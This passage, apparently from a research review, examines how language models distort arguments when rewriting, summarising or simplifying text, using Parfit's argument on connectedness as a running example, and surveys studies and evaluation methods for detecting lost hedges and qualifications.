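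A rewrite can also keep a hedging word but change its meaning. "You may care less about your distant future" still contains "may", but it now expresses permission instead of doubt. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes datasets in which annotators mark each expression of uncertainty together with the statement it affects, because a list of hedging words can't show what the author is unsure about. It also cites research from 2023 in which ChatGPT had particular difficulty with conditional causal claims softened by hedges. Parfit's argument also combines "if" and "may", though it isn't causal.

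The everyday reading of "connectedness" can reverse the passage's conclusion. Suppose a man thinks fondly of himself at eighty, but by then will have forgotten most of his present life and abandoned his plans. He has few of the links that Parfit means, so the passage suggests that he may rationally care somewhat less about that old man. A rewrite about feeling close to your future self would suggest that he should care as much as ever. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) classifies the risks of having models interpret ambiguous and value-laden terms. Parfit defines his term, so it is less ambiguous than those, but the definition may come many pages before the passage that a user pastes in.

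### Edits that alter an essay's argument

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes the most direct comparison of how models and people revise the same arguments. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion and expansion.

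They then measured how far each essay had moved in meaning, much as Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, into a region with no student essays. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but they were substantial even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

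Such measurements also respond to style, so a large shift doesn't prove that an essay's claim has changed. The researchers' examples are more convincing evidence of changed claims. One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the student's reason now counted against the conclusion.

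In another essay, a student listed four objections to self-driving cars, granted that "both sides make valid points", and concluded in favour of them. GPT-5 mini's general revision reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It ended by calling continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", which turned the student's assessment into a recommendation, though one for society rather than for the reader's own life.

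The models received the expert's comments with every kind of request, and those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model that changed an argument when asked to correct grammar may therefore have been responding to the comments. But the comments can't be the whole explanation, because emotional language changed even more without them.

This study measured register as well as meaning. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students changed no part of speech by much more than 5%. Positive words rose by 37% to 54%, words associated with trust by 17% to 53%, and negative words by 24% to 38%. The rise in negative words suggests that the models did not simply become more encouraging. However, the researchers counted emotional words from a fixed list, so even a sober sentence about crashes and safety would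 have raised the totals. They also did not check whether the essays that changed most in register also changed most in argument.

*Semantic degradation of scientific text in AI editing* reports, from a close reading of edited scientific prose, that the model shifted the balance between certainty and doubt by moving emphasis, without introducing factual errors. A fact-checker could therefore miss changes that the author would reject.

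### Essays written with a model's help

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly chose 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had the model write less than 40% of their text, if any, and the other 27 as heavy users. A judge model then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

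The share of essays that were neutral was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. Light users' essays resembled those written without a model.

Comparing the heavy users with the 45 people who had no access can't show that the model changed anyone's conclusion. The researchers randomised access, but people chose how heavily to use the model. Those who had no strong opinion about money, or little interest in the task, may have been more willing to let the model write, and might have written neutral essays anyway. The randomised comparison would be between all 55 people with access and the 45 without it.

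Most of this is new writing rather than rewriting, and the result doesn't suggest a shift toward self-help. The essays were about whether money brings happiness, a question that readily invites popular advice, but the reported shift was toward not taking sides. The researchers did not classify the essays by genre, so some neutral essays may still have ended with a lesson.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would have missed the problem.

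The study's third part concerns peer reviews at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. A detection program classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for 2026 as written by models. The researchers compared pairs of reviews for about 9,000 papers, with one review in each pair attributed by the program to a person and the other to a model. The models' scores averaged 4.43 and the people's 4.13, a gap of 0.3, though the study's abstract describes it as a full point. People were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while models were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. The reviews are new judgments rather than rewrites, but they show that two reviews can look equally professional and still apply different standards.

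These experiments used only small, cheap models for writing and editing, and several newer generations have since replaced them. Stronger models might avoid an error like the reversed reason, but it is less clear whether they would keep the "perhaps".

### Broader claims in shorter texts

Summaries are harder to judge than edits because they have to leave something out. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore counted only changes that made a finding broader than in the original. They did not measure register. One abstract reported that two specified weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and it mentioned the patients' other treatments. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the period and the comparison.

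Taken together, the models' summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the abstracts did. With a simple prompt, Llama 3.3 broadened a conclusion in 71% of its summaries of medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22%. Warning a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion.

The broader claims often still contained a "may" or a "suggests", so a summary can preserve an author's uncertainty while broadening the claim. A summary can also keep the scope but remove the doubt, as "It is rational for some people, other things equal, to care somewhat less" does with Parfit's argument.

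Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening the claim, because the past tense limits a finding to the people in the study. That doesn't apply to philosophy like Parfit's, which doesn't report findings from a sample. The loss of words like "some" and "most" is more relevant.

Peters and Chin-Yee's figures give little support to the idea that models habitually turn findings into recommendations. They published a breakdown for four older models, each of which summarised the same 200 abstracts with a simple prompt. In those 800 summaries, the models added a recommendation 19 times and removed one 30 times. A model with a strong tendency to give advice should have added more than it removed. However, scientific abstracts may leave less room for advice than philosophical essays do, and they did not publish the same breakdown for the newer models.

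They also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

So people can condense a paper heavily without broadening its conclusions. But these people were specialists writing for specialists, and didn't need to change register. Writers who also had to make the text suitable for a general audience might have done worse, as university press officers often do.

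### Lost criticism and lost disagreement

Of the seven changes, deleting an objection is the hardest to find in existing measurements. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who asked models to review 742 books and compared their reviews with those on Goodreads. They scored each review's sentiment from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The average score for each book ranged over the whole scale when people wrote the reviews, but was mostly above 0.85 when the chat version of Llama 2 wrote them.

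Wu and colleagues think this probably comes from post-training, in which a general preference for positive text affects answers that shouldn't be positive. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that less variety can also be an improvement, since post-training should make answers less toxic and more accurate. But a harsh review can be accurate, and someone choosing a book would want to know about it.

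The models in this experiment received only a book's title and, in some versions, a reviewer to imitate, whereas a model summarising a critical essay can repeat criticism from the text. The result therefore suggests a tendency that might lead models to omit objections, but it doesn't show that they do. The models tested are also several generations old.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether models can reproduce philosophers' disagreements. They asked seven models, including a version of Llama they had fine-tuned, to answer a survey of philosophical opinions as each of 277 professional philosophers. The models were given profiles that included the philosophers' specialisms and where they had trained. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance of the philosophers' answers to a question was 0.062, compared with between 0.026 and 0.043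 for the models. The models also tended to give specialists in the same field much the same views.

If a model predicts that specialists will agree, its summaries might smooth away unusual positions. This is a guess, because Shi and Haupt studied survey answers and did not measure rewriting or register. Their method also makes some loss of variety likely. They set the temperature to zero, so the models gave their most probable answer for each philosopher. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues more generally that a single answer from such a model isn't a random draw from the population it imitates. A model that can describe the division among philosophers may still give the majority's answer every time. The comparison is also uneven, because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, while the models answered between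 36% and 70%.

### Whether the new register causes the loss

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing register, in an experiment on single sentences. The researchers gave five models 397 one-sentence scientific findings and asked them to paraphrase each one and, separately, to rewrite it as a sentence that a *New York Times* journalist might publish. They also had the models paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports and, separately, simplify them for patients. They used a judge model to assess whether each result or its source sounded more certain. The table shows how often certainty changed in either direction.

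| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Every model changed the certainty of findings more often when it wrote news. Averaged over the five models, the share of findings changed this way rose from 50.6% to 64.3%, and nearly all of the increase came from sentences that sounded more certain than the source. Claude and Gemini wrote like science journalists, using phrases like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find", and its rate rose much less. Larger models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed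 the certainty of 55.7% of findings when it wrote news.

The exact percentages are uncertain because certainty is hard to judge. The 129 people who checked a sample of the sentences agreed only weakly with one another, though the judge model's judgments were closer to their average than a typical person's were. In an earlier check of 100 sentence pairs that should have been equally certain, the judge model rated one sentence as more certain in 13 pairs. Such errors affect both tasks, so the difference between paraphrase and news is more reliable than either figure alone.

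Belem and colleagues also checked whether the models sounded more certain only because they had shortened the sentences. Shorter results were more likely to sound more certain, but news writing still had an effect after a statistical adjustment for length. Among results within one word of the source's length, several models still made about 45% to 55% of the news sentences more certain. This is the best evidence so far that compression isn't the only reason models remove words like "may".

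This result isn't evidence of genre collapse, because the researchers had asked for news. They also didn't score how journalistic each sentence was, so they can't say whether the most journalistic sentences gained the most certainty. The instructions for paraphrase and news differed in other ways too. When paraphrasing, the models had to avoid copying phrases from the source, which may have forced them to replace hedges they would otherwise have kept. Without that rule, the gap between paraphrase and news might have been wider.

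The models may have been imitating journalists, but they changed the certainty of findings more often than journalists did. The judge found a change of certainty in 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' sentences, compared with 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about the same findings. This comparison favours the journalists, because Belem and colleagues used only findings that raters had already judged to be a close match to their news versions.

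The radiology results don't fit a simple claim that popular language makes statements more certain. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when they simplified a sentence than when they paraphrased it. But the simplifying instructions also told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation, and the paraphrasing instructions did not. The result therefore shows only that models can write more plainly without changing certainty more often than when they paraphrase.

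The increase in certainty also seems to conflict with the neutral essays about money and with Kim and colleagues' finding that models take strong stands less often than people. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model writing its own essay has to choose a position, and a cautious one is safe. When it reports someone else's finding, the position is already given, and it may drop the hedges as unnecessary. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's belief in a claim and its tendency to strengthen that claim.

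They suggest two other causes, which correspond to the training-text and preference views. Models may have learned from their training text that journalists write confidently, or post-training may have taught them to sound decisive. Their experiment can't separate the two. When they made the models always choose the most probable next word (a temperature of zero), certainty changed more often, mostly upward, which would make sense if confident wording is also more typical. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for scope, with the odds of a generalised conclusion 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

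Compression and register are also harder to separate than a word count suggests. The compressed Parfit passage has 39 words. Here is a version in 27, written for illustration, which keeps all six commitments:

> If our concern for our own future rests on psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, then it may be rational, other things being equal, to care somewhat less about our distant future. Even so, great imprudence may still be wrong.

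The self-help version keeps none of the six qualifications, and at 31 words it can't be excused for lack of space. But the plain rewrite that keeps all six has 80 words. Specialist prose can express a qualification in two words of Latin, while a writer for general readers may need a whole clause. A model that has to write plainly in 39 words, the same length as the original, must therefore leave something out.

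No study has varied register and length independently on the same philosophical argument. Such a study would need to include plain versions with no length limit, to test whether they keep conditions ("if") and hedges ("may") when there is room for them.

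## Whether instructions, context or retraining prevent the shift

A model may omit an argument's conditions even when it has room for them, so a user may want to ask for them explicitly. If vague requests cause the shift toward self-help, precise instructions should prevent it. A shift that persists despite clear instructions would suggest that training is the cause.

### Asking for several answers at once

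Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt, Verbalized Sampling, that is meant to avoid mode collapse without retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee "with their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke.

They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to whatever the user asks. If the user asks for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, and in their example the same pun about a mugged coffee comes back five times. If the user asks for five jokes, the model still gives the most typical answer, but that answer is a list, and lists usually contain different jokes. If the user also asks for probabilities, the model has to describe a distribution, which should resemble the one the base model learned.

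Their diversity scores measure how far apart the answers are in meaning, with 100 as the maximum:

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time did, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. But simply asking for all the answers in one list accounts for 59% of the gain on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also finds that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as the plain list, or slightly worse.

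There is better support for the idea that models can describe variety they don't produce. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the spread of people's answers more accurately when it stated a distribution than when researchers ran it ten times and counted its answers. On text tasks, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 for the stated distributions and 0.29 for the repeated runs. (Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a distribution, so the true difference may be smaller.)

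Prompting with Verbalized Sampling doesn't undo all the effects of post-training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some layers of post-trained models to their earlier state. The restored models gave more varied answers than the unrestored ones, even when both used this prompt.

More variety doesn't ensure that any answer keeps the source's genre, since five different answers can all be pep talks. If the list contains four pep talks and one faithful summary of Parfit, the user has to recognise the faithful one, probably without having read the original. The probabilities don't help with this, because they describe how common an answer is rather than how accurate it is.

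Verbalized Sampling might still make self-help less frequent. In the made-up example of sharpening, a base model would write self-help 10% of the time, and preference training has raised this to 55%. If the prompt fully restored the base model's distribution, a random pick from the list would be self-help only 10% of the time. But if the base model already wrote self-help 55% of the time, restoring its distribution wouldn't help.

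### Giving the model more text to start from

In *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, Ghods, Liu and colleagues compared stories that people had posted on Reddit with stories by four models, including GPT-4o. When the models received only a story idea of a few sentences, their stories were much more alike than people's. On a measure of stylistic variation, people scored 2.11 and the models 0.34 to 0.50. In a second collection, where the models finished a human story from its first half, people scored 1.49 and the models 1.67 to 2.40, and a measure of similarity in meaning no longer separated the two groups. Giving the models 30% or 70% of the story instead of half made little difference.

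Ghods and colleagues suggest that models write alike because they all start from nothing, and that even random material can move them away from that shared starting point. I don't put much weight on this. The models varied more in style than the people they were imitating, which makes me suspect the measure. A note on the paper calls it a deliberately provocative class project whose results mostly reveal flaws in such metrics. The two conditions also used different collections of stories.

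Even with the extra context, the models' stories were more positive in tone than the human stories, about 30% of which were negative. This held in both collections. So context may restore variety to the models' stories without removing the cheerfulness they share with self-help.

A pasted chapter of philosophy also gives the model context, and much more than a story idea does. But a model finishing a story writes more of the same kind of text, while a model asked to explain a chapter has to write a new kind. Even when continuing a 500-word passage of human writing, most models drifted from the human style, Milička and colleagues found.

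### Poems that rhyme against instructions

Heuser tested whether instructions can overcome a favoured form. He had nine models write 15,018 poems in response to 22 prompts, some asking for rhyme, some for no rhyme, and some for just a poem. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 95% of the poems rhymed. When it asked for unrhymed verse, 53% still did, with rates from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. In his historical collection, 4% of the poems by postwar poets rhymed.

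The 53% probably overstates how often models fail to follow an instruction they understand. Some of the prompts asked for blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman without mentioning rhyme, and every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse, perhaps because they misunderstood the term. The instructions also had a large effect, cutting the rate from 95% to 53%. Newer models may well follow such instructions better. Still, the request view can't easily explain why a model rhymes when the user has told it not to.

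In a second experiment, Heuser gave models the first five lines of historical poems and asked for the rest, again without mentioning rhyme. When completing postwar poems, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 rhymed about 60% of the time and the base version about 10%. Five lines of mostly unrhymed verse were usually enough to keep the base model from rhyming, but not the instruction-tuned one. This is strong evidence that post-training can strengthen a model's preference for a conventional form, though it doesn't show whether training on example answers or training on preferences caused the change.

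Heuser also checked whether rhyming poems were more likely than others to appear in the training data, and found they weren't. This counts against the simplest explanation based on training text. But he searched for poems from literary collections, so his search would have missed song lyrics and greeting cards.

Rhyme may be harder to suppress than advice, because a model has to avoid rhyme at the end of every line but can often avoid advice by leaving out a closing paragraph.

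### Instructions about claims

Belem and colleagues came closest to testing an instruction to keep words like "may". They told models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction to include nothing unsupported, and then another to preserve the original certainty. With all three instructions, the share of scientific findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news versions.

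The instruction about certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, so the models no longer overstated findings on average. But they still changed the certainty of about two in five findings, so someone reading a single summary could still be misled. Van Nuenen similarly found that requests to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third but didn't reverse them.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* shows that instructions can also make models too cautious in their claims. The study gave models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, with nine different requests. When asked only to polish a paragraph, the models added hardly any qualifications that the text didn't support. Recent GPT models added many more when asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, or simply to make it scientifically accurate, and they added the most when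 the request mentioned the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. The models softened 3–11% of the original claims when polishing and 14–33% under most of the requests that mentioned review.

The same model treated the same claims differently depending on what the user asked for, which is good evidence for the request view. But this also means that a specialist brief could distort Parfit's argument. When writing for a critical reader, a model might produce "The argument does not establish that lesser concern is rational." That sentence replaces Parfit's claim with a criticism of it, even though it sounds careful. Two doctoral students checked 60 of the study's added qualifications against the full papers, and both judged 36 of them redundant.

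A brief should therefore ask the model to keep the author's qualifications, not to check the claims. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in automated peer review, used prompts to make papers sound more or less confident without changing their scope or evidence, and it reports that the rewrites preserved the content. That suggests a precise brief can change the wording of a text without changing its substance. A prompt that changes how confident the text sounds would be wrong for Parfit, though, because his "may" is part of his claim.

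### A specific brief for Parfit's argument

Here is a brief for the compressed passage:

> Summarise this passage for a philosopher who works on personal identity. Keep every condition. Keep modal words such as "may" in the sense they have in the passage. Add no advice.

| Instruction | What it should protect |
|---|---|
| Write for a philosopher who works on personal identity | The degrees, because this reader will expect "connectedness" in its technical sense |
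| Keep every condition | The opening "if" and the phrase "other things equal" |
| Keep modal words | The "may" in "it may be rational" |
| Add no advice | The same "may", by stopping the claim from becoming an order |

This covers only four of the six commitments. A model could follow every instruction and still write:

> If our reasons to care about our own future rest on psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, then it may be rational, other things equal, to disregard our distant future.

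The words "somewhat less" are missing because they are neither a condition nor a modal word, and the reservation about imprudence is missing too. The ban on advice might make a model more likely to delete that reservation, because it sounds like a moral warning. The brief needs two more instructions, "Keep words of degree such as 'somewhat'" and "Keep any reservation or reply to an objection". A third, "Add no doubts that the author does not raise", would guard against defensive writing.

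*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) found that slightly more complex instructions made summaries of abstracts less similar in meaning to the originals, while repeating key sentences in the prompt made the wording more similar. Copying raises these similarity scores, so they are weak evidence of faithfulness. A user could still try repeating the sentence that contains the argument's conditions and hedges, such as "if" and "may", in the prompt.

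Nobody appears to have tested this brief, or one like it, on a philosophical argument. Only its description of the reader is specific to Parfit, so a developer could include the brief in a model's standing instructions. That would help users who don't know that an argument's conditions need to be kept.

### Examples and retraining

Users can also give a model examples of the style they want. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what to say, and asked for a text in that person's style. Across more than 400 writers, the models matched the style more closely in news and email than in blogs and forums, where they often wrote in a generic tone. Adding more samples helped little. Abstracts are at least as conventional as news stories, so examples might work better for a scholarly summary than for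 a personal blog.

Retraining can do more than examples, at least for style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models and trained writers imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers with graduate training in creative writing compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the odds of these readers choosing the model's passage as closer to the author's style were 0.16 times the odds of choosing the human one. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, that ratio rose to 8.16, meaning readers chose the model's passage about 74% of the time. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

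Retraining removed habits that instructions and examples had left in place, as the training views predict. The fine-tuned models had also received far more of each author's writing than the prompted ones, but imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on. The experiment measured style and quality, not faithfulness to an argument, so a model fine-tuned on Parfit might sound just like him while dropping his conditions. General readers might not notice even differences in style, since in this study they judged the prompted passages about as close to the author's style as the human ones.

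*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* asks how much human data it takes to restore variety. It fine-tuned four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, using a method (LoRA) that trains a small set of added weights. In one experiment the data were people's answers to three large opinion surveys, and in another they were Python programs. The study measures variety with a ratio:

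> R = chance that two of the model's answers match ÷ chance that two people's answers match

An R of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a higher R means it is less varied. For example, if people split evenly between two options, two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model picks one option 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so R is 0.82 / 0.5, or 1.64.

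Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 on the surveys. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. One Qwen model started at 0.99 on an American survey and rose as high as 2.22 before coming back down. On the programming tasks, the two Qwen models started out more varied than people and the two Gemma models less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level.

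The paper also proves that the difference between the two chances is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore match its variety. This guarantee is of little use for long texts, because the divergence adds up over every token and the limit soon exceeds 1, the largest possible difference.

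These results show that the kind of narrowing seen in Olmo 3's training need not be permanent, but not how to stop a model writing self-help. Matching human variety in survey answers takes a few thousand multiple-choice responses. The equivalent for philosophy would be faithful summaries by people who understand the arguments, and nobody knows how many a model would need.

### Comparing briefs across stages of training

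A direct test would use the same philosophical arguments with three briefs: an open one ("explain this"), the specific one above with its extra instructions, and one with no instructions that shows three other arguments and faithful summaries of them. Researchers would try each brief on a base model and on its checkpoints after fine-tuning and after preference training, then score genre and commitments separately. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) uses a similar design for style. It has models write abstracts after seeing three by the same author, then compares the results with those from no examples and from LoRA.

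A base model continues text instead of following requests, so it would need the open and specific briefs written as documents. The passage could come first, followed by a heading such as "Explanation" or "Summary for specialists in personal identity". The post-trained models should receive this version as well as the ordinary request, because otherwise a difference in format could look like an effect of training. The brief made of examples could be identical for every model.

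If vague requests are the main cause, self-help should appear with the open brief and almost disappear with the other two, whatever the stage of training. The stage at which self-help became common with the open brief would suggest whether it came from the web text, the example answers or the raters.

A specific brief could reduce the shift under either view of training, so the most informative result would be the shift that remains. If a post-trained model given the brief still added advice or dropped conditions when the base model didn't, the request couldn't be the whole explanation. If adding examples then removed the remaining shift, the model would be able to write a faithful summary, but not from a description alone. Users would then do better to paste in a good summary of another argument than to write a longer brief.

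## How an evaluation can detect meaning lost through a change of register

Comparing briefs across stages of training is informative only if researchers can tell which answers have lost commitments. Reading every answer against its source takes an expert's time, and the common automatic checks can give a high score to a rewrite that no longer makes the author's claim.

### Why common checks miss the loss

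One popular check is embedding similarity, which measures how close a rewrite is to its source using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together.

Embeddings seem to reflect what a text is about much better than what kind of text it is. Wettig and colleagues grouped the web pages in their collection into 24 clusters with similar embeddings. They compared these clusters with their labels for topic and format, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they match completely. The clusters scored 0.46 with topic and 0.13 with format. With 576 clusters, both scores stayed within 0.03 of these values.

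A self-help version of Parfit has the same topic as the original, so an embedding model could easily score the two as very similar. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from clustering whole web pages with one embedding model. Direct comparisons of two texts look no better, although they might pick up some differences that clustering hides. To test their judge model, Belem and colleagues had two other models edit 400 scientific findings as little as possible to make them more or less certain. Strengthening a finding typically took two word changes, such as replacing "suggested" with "strongly support". The median similarity between the original and edited sentences was close to 1.

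Similarity scores can also miss changes in hedging when whole papers are rewritten. For *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference submissions in a confident style and in a cautious one. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words and the cautious ones 13.6, yet their similarity scores were 0.999 and 0.998. The study uses these scores as evidence that the rewrites preserved the papers' content. They may well have, but scores that barely differ despite a seventeenfold difference in hedging are poor evidence that the rewrites kept every hedge.

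Some evaluators instead use a factual consistency metric, which estimates whether the source supports each statement in a summary. These metrics can give faithful summaries low scores. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, altered summaries in seven ways that should not have changed the facts, including paraphrase and simplification. All six metrics they tested were sensitive to some of these changes. One of them, UniEval, consistently failed on statements reworded as logically equivalent negations. GPT-4o made the alterations and no person checked them all, so some may have changed the facts and deserved lower scores. Still, a metric that marks down simple wording would penalise the plain rewrite of Parfit for its style.

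Existing metrics are also poor at assessing information that a plain-language summary adds to its source, according to a pilot study in *PlainQAFact* (2025). A self-help rewrite adds a good deal, such as a daily exercise and a promise that the exercise will help.

Omissions are harder still to detect, because the rewrite contains nothing to check. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some pieces removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that combines how many omissions a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. That model is now old, but the problem persists. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a clinical note that recorded a critical examination finding twice. The researchers made one copy without either mention and another that left a trace of the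 finding in the doctor's conclusions. A judge model that assessed the note as a whole passed both copies. A fact-by-fact check identified the missing finding in the first copy, but no check flagged the second. A summary of Parfit could go undetected in the same way as the second copy if it mentioned "connectedness" in its last line but never made the conclusion depend on it.

Asking a judge model which version is better could reward the loss of meaning. *Style over Substance?* used six language models as reviewers, and they scored the confident version of a paper above the cautious one between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested. These models were judging research quality, not faithfulness,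 but a judge with the same preference for confidence would probably prefer "It is rational" to "it may be rational".

### The Semantic Audit

Asking the judge about meaning instead of quality is an improvement, but fluent rewriting can still mislead it. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, measured this with the Semantic Audit, which plants one change in each of 80 short passages on different topics, taken from a public dataset of text written by language models. Forty changes altered a modal word such as "may", 29 altered a frequency or quantity (such as "some" to "all"), and 11 altered the precision of a claim (such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent").

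Four judge models assessed every planted change under three conditions:

- *Bare edit.* The rest of the passage stayed as it was.
- *Rewrite.* Another copy of Gemma 4 31B, one of the four judges, had reworded every other sentence but kept the altered sentence word for word.
- *Checklist.* The judge saw the same rewrites, but its prompt told it to check every qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject any passage that changed one, even if the gist matched.

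Each time, the judge had the original passage for comparison. It also assessed a copy that differed only in its heading, which it should have approved, and a denial of the original, which it should have rejected. The planted change altered the meaning in all three conditions, so every approval in this table is a mistake:

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
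| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Kaliutau then compared conditions using only the passages for which a judge gave a usable answer in both. Rewording the surrounding prose raised every judge's rate of false approval, by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. Adding the checklist lowered it by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No passage moved in the opposite direction in any comparison. The judges gave no usable answer in 36 of 960 calls, so five of the eight comparisons missed the completeness standard Kaliutau had set beforehand. But all eight effects would keep their direction whatever the missing answers had been.

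One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted change replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit because the new word altered the claim. It approved the rewrite, although it noted a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". When given the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change in frequency.

In this case DeepSeek evidently detected the word but classed it as unimportant, which was unusual. Only eight of its 60 explanations for wrongly approving a rewrite contained both the original word and its replacement, and none of Gemma's 61 did. A checklist may therefore help both by directing the judge to small words and by specifying that they matter.

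The audit has several weaknesses. A single annotator chose the passages and changes, and a single model did all the rewriting. A review of 24 rewrites found that 20 may have changed the meaning in some way besides the planted change. These unplanned changes can't easily explain why rewording increased false approval, since they gave the judges an extra reason to reject. But they might explain part of the checklist's success, because a judge could have rejected a passage for an unplanned change and missed the planted one.

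The checklist may also make judges reject good paraphrases. The audit can't measure how often this happens, because its only faithful candidate was the original with a different heading. Even so, GLM rejected eight of 77 such copies when given the checklist.

The audit's rewrites were in plain professional prose, so it tests a change of wording rather than a move to self-help. None of the judges was among the strongest models available. The audit is good evidence that new wording can hide a changed commitment, but it doesn't measure how often a popular style would do so.

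### A protocol in nine steps

Nobody appears to have run the following procedure as a whole, but most of its steps respond to failures researchers have already seen.

1. Fix the brief. Write down the exact request, the intended reader and the purpose, and decide which genres would satisfy them. Otherwise, anyone defending a pep talk can argue afterwards that "explain this" invited one.

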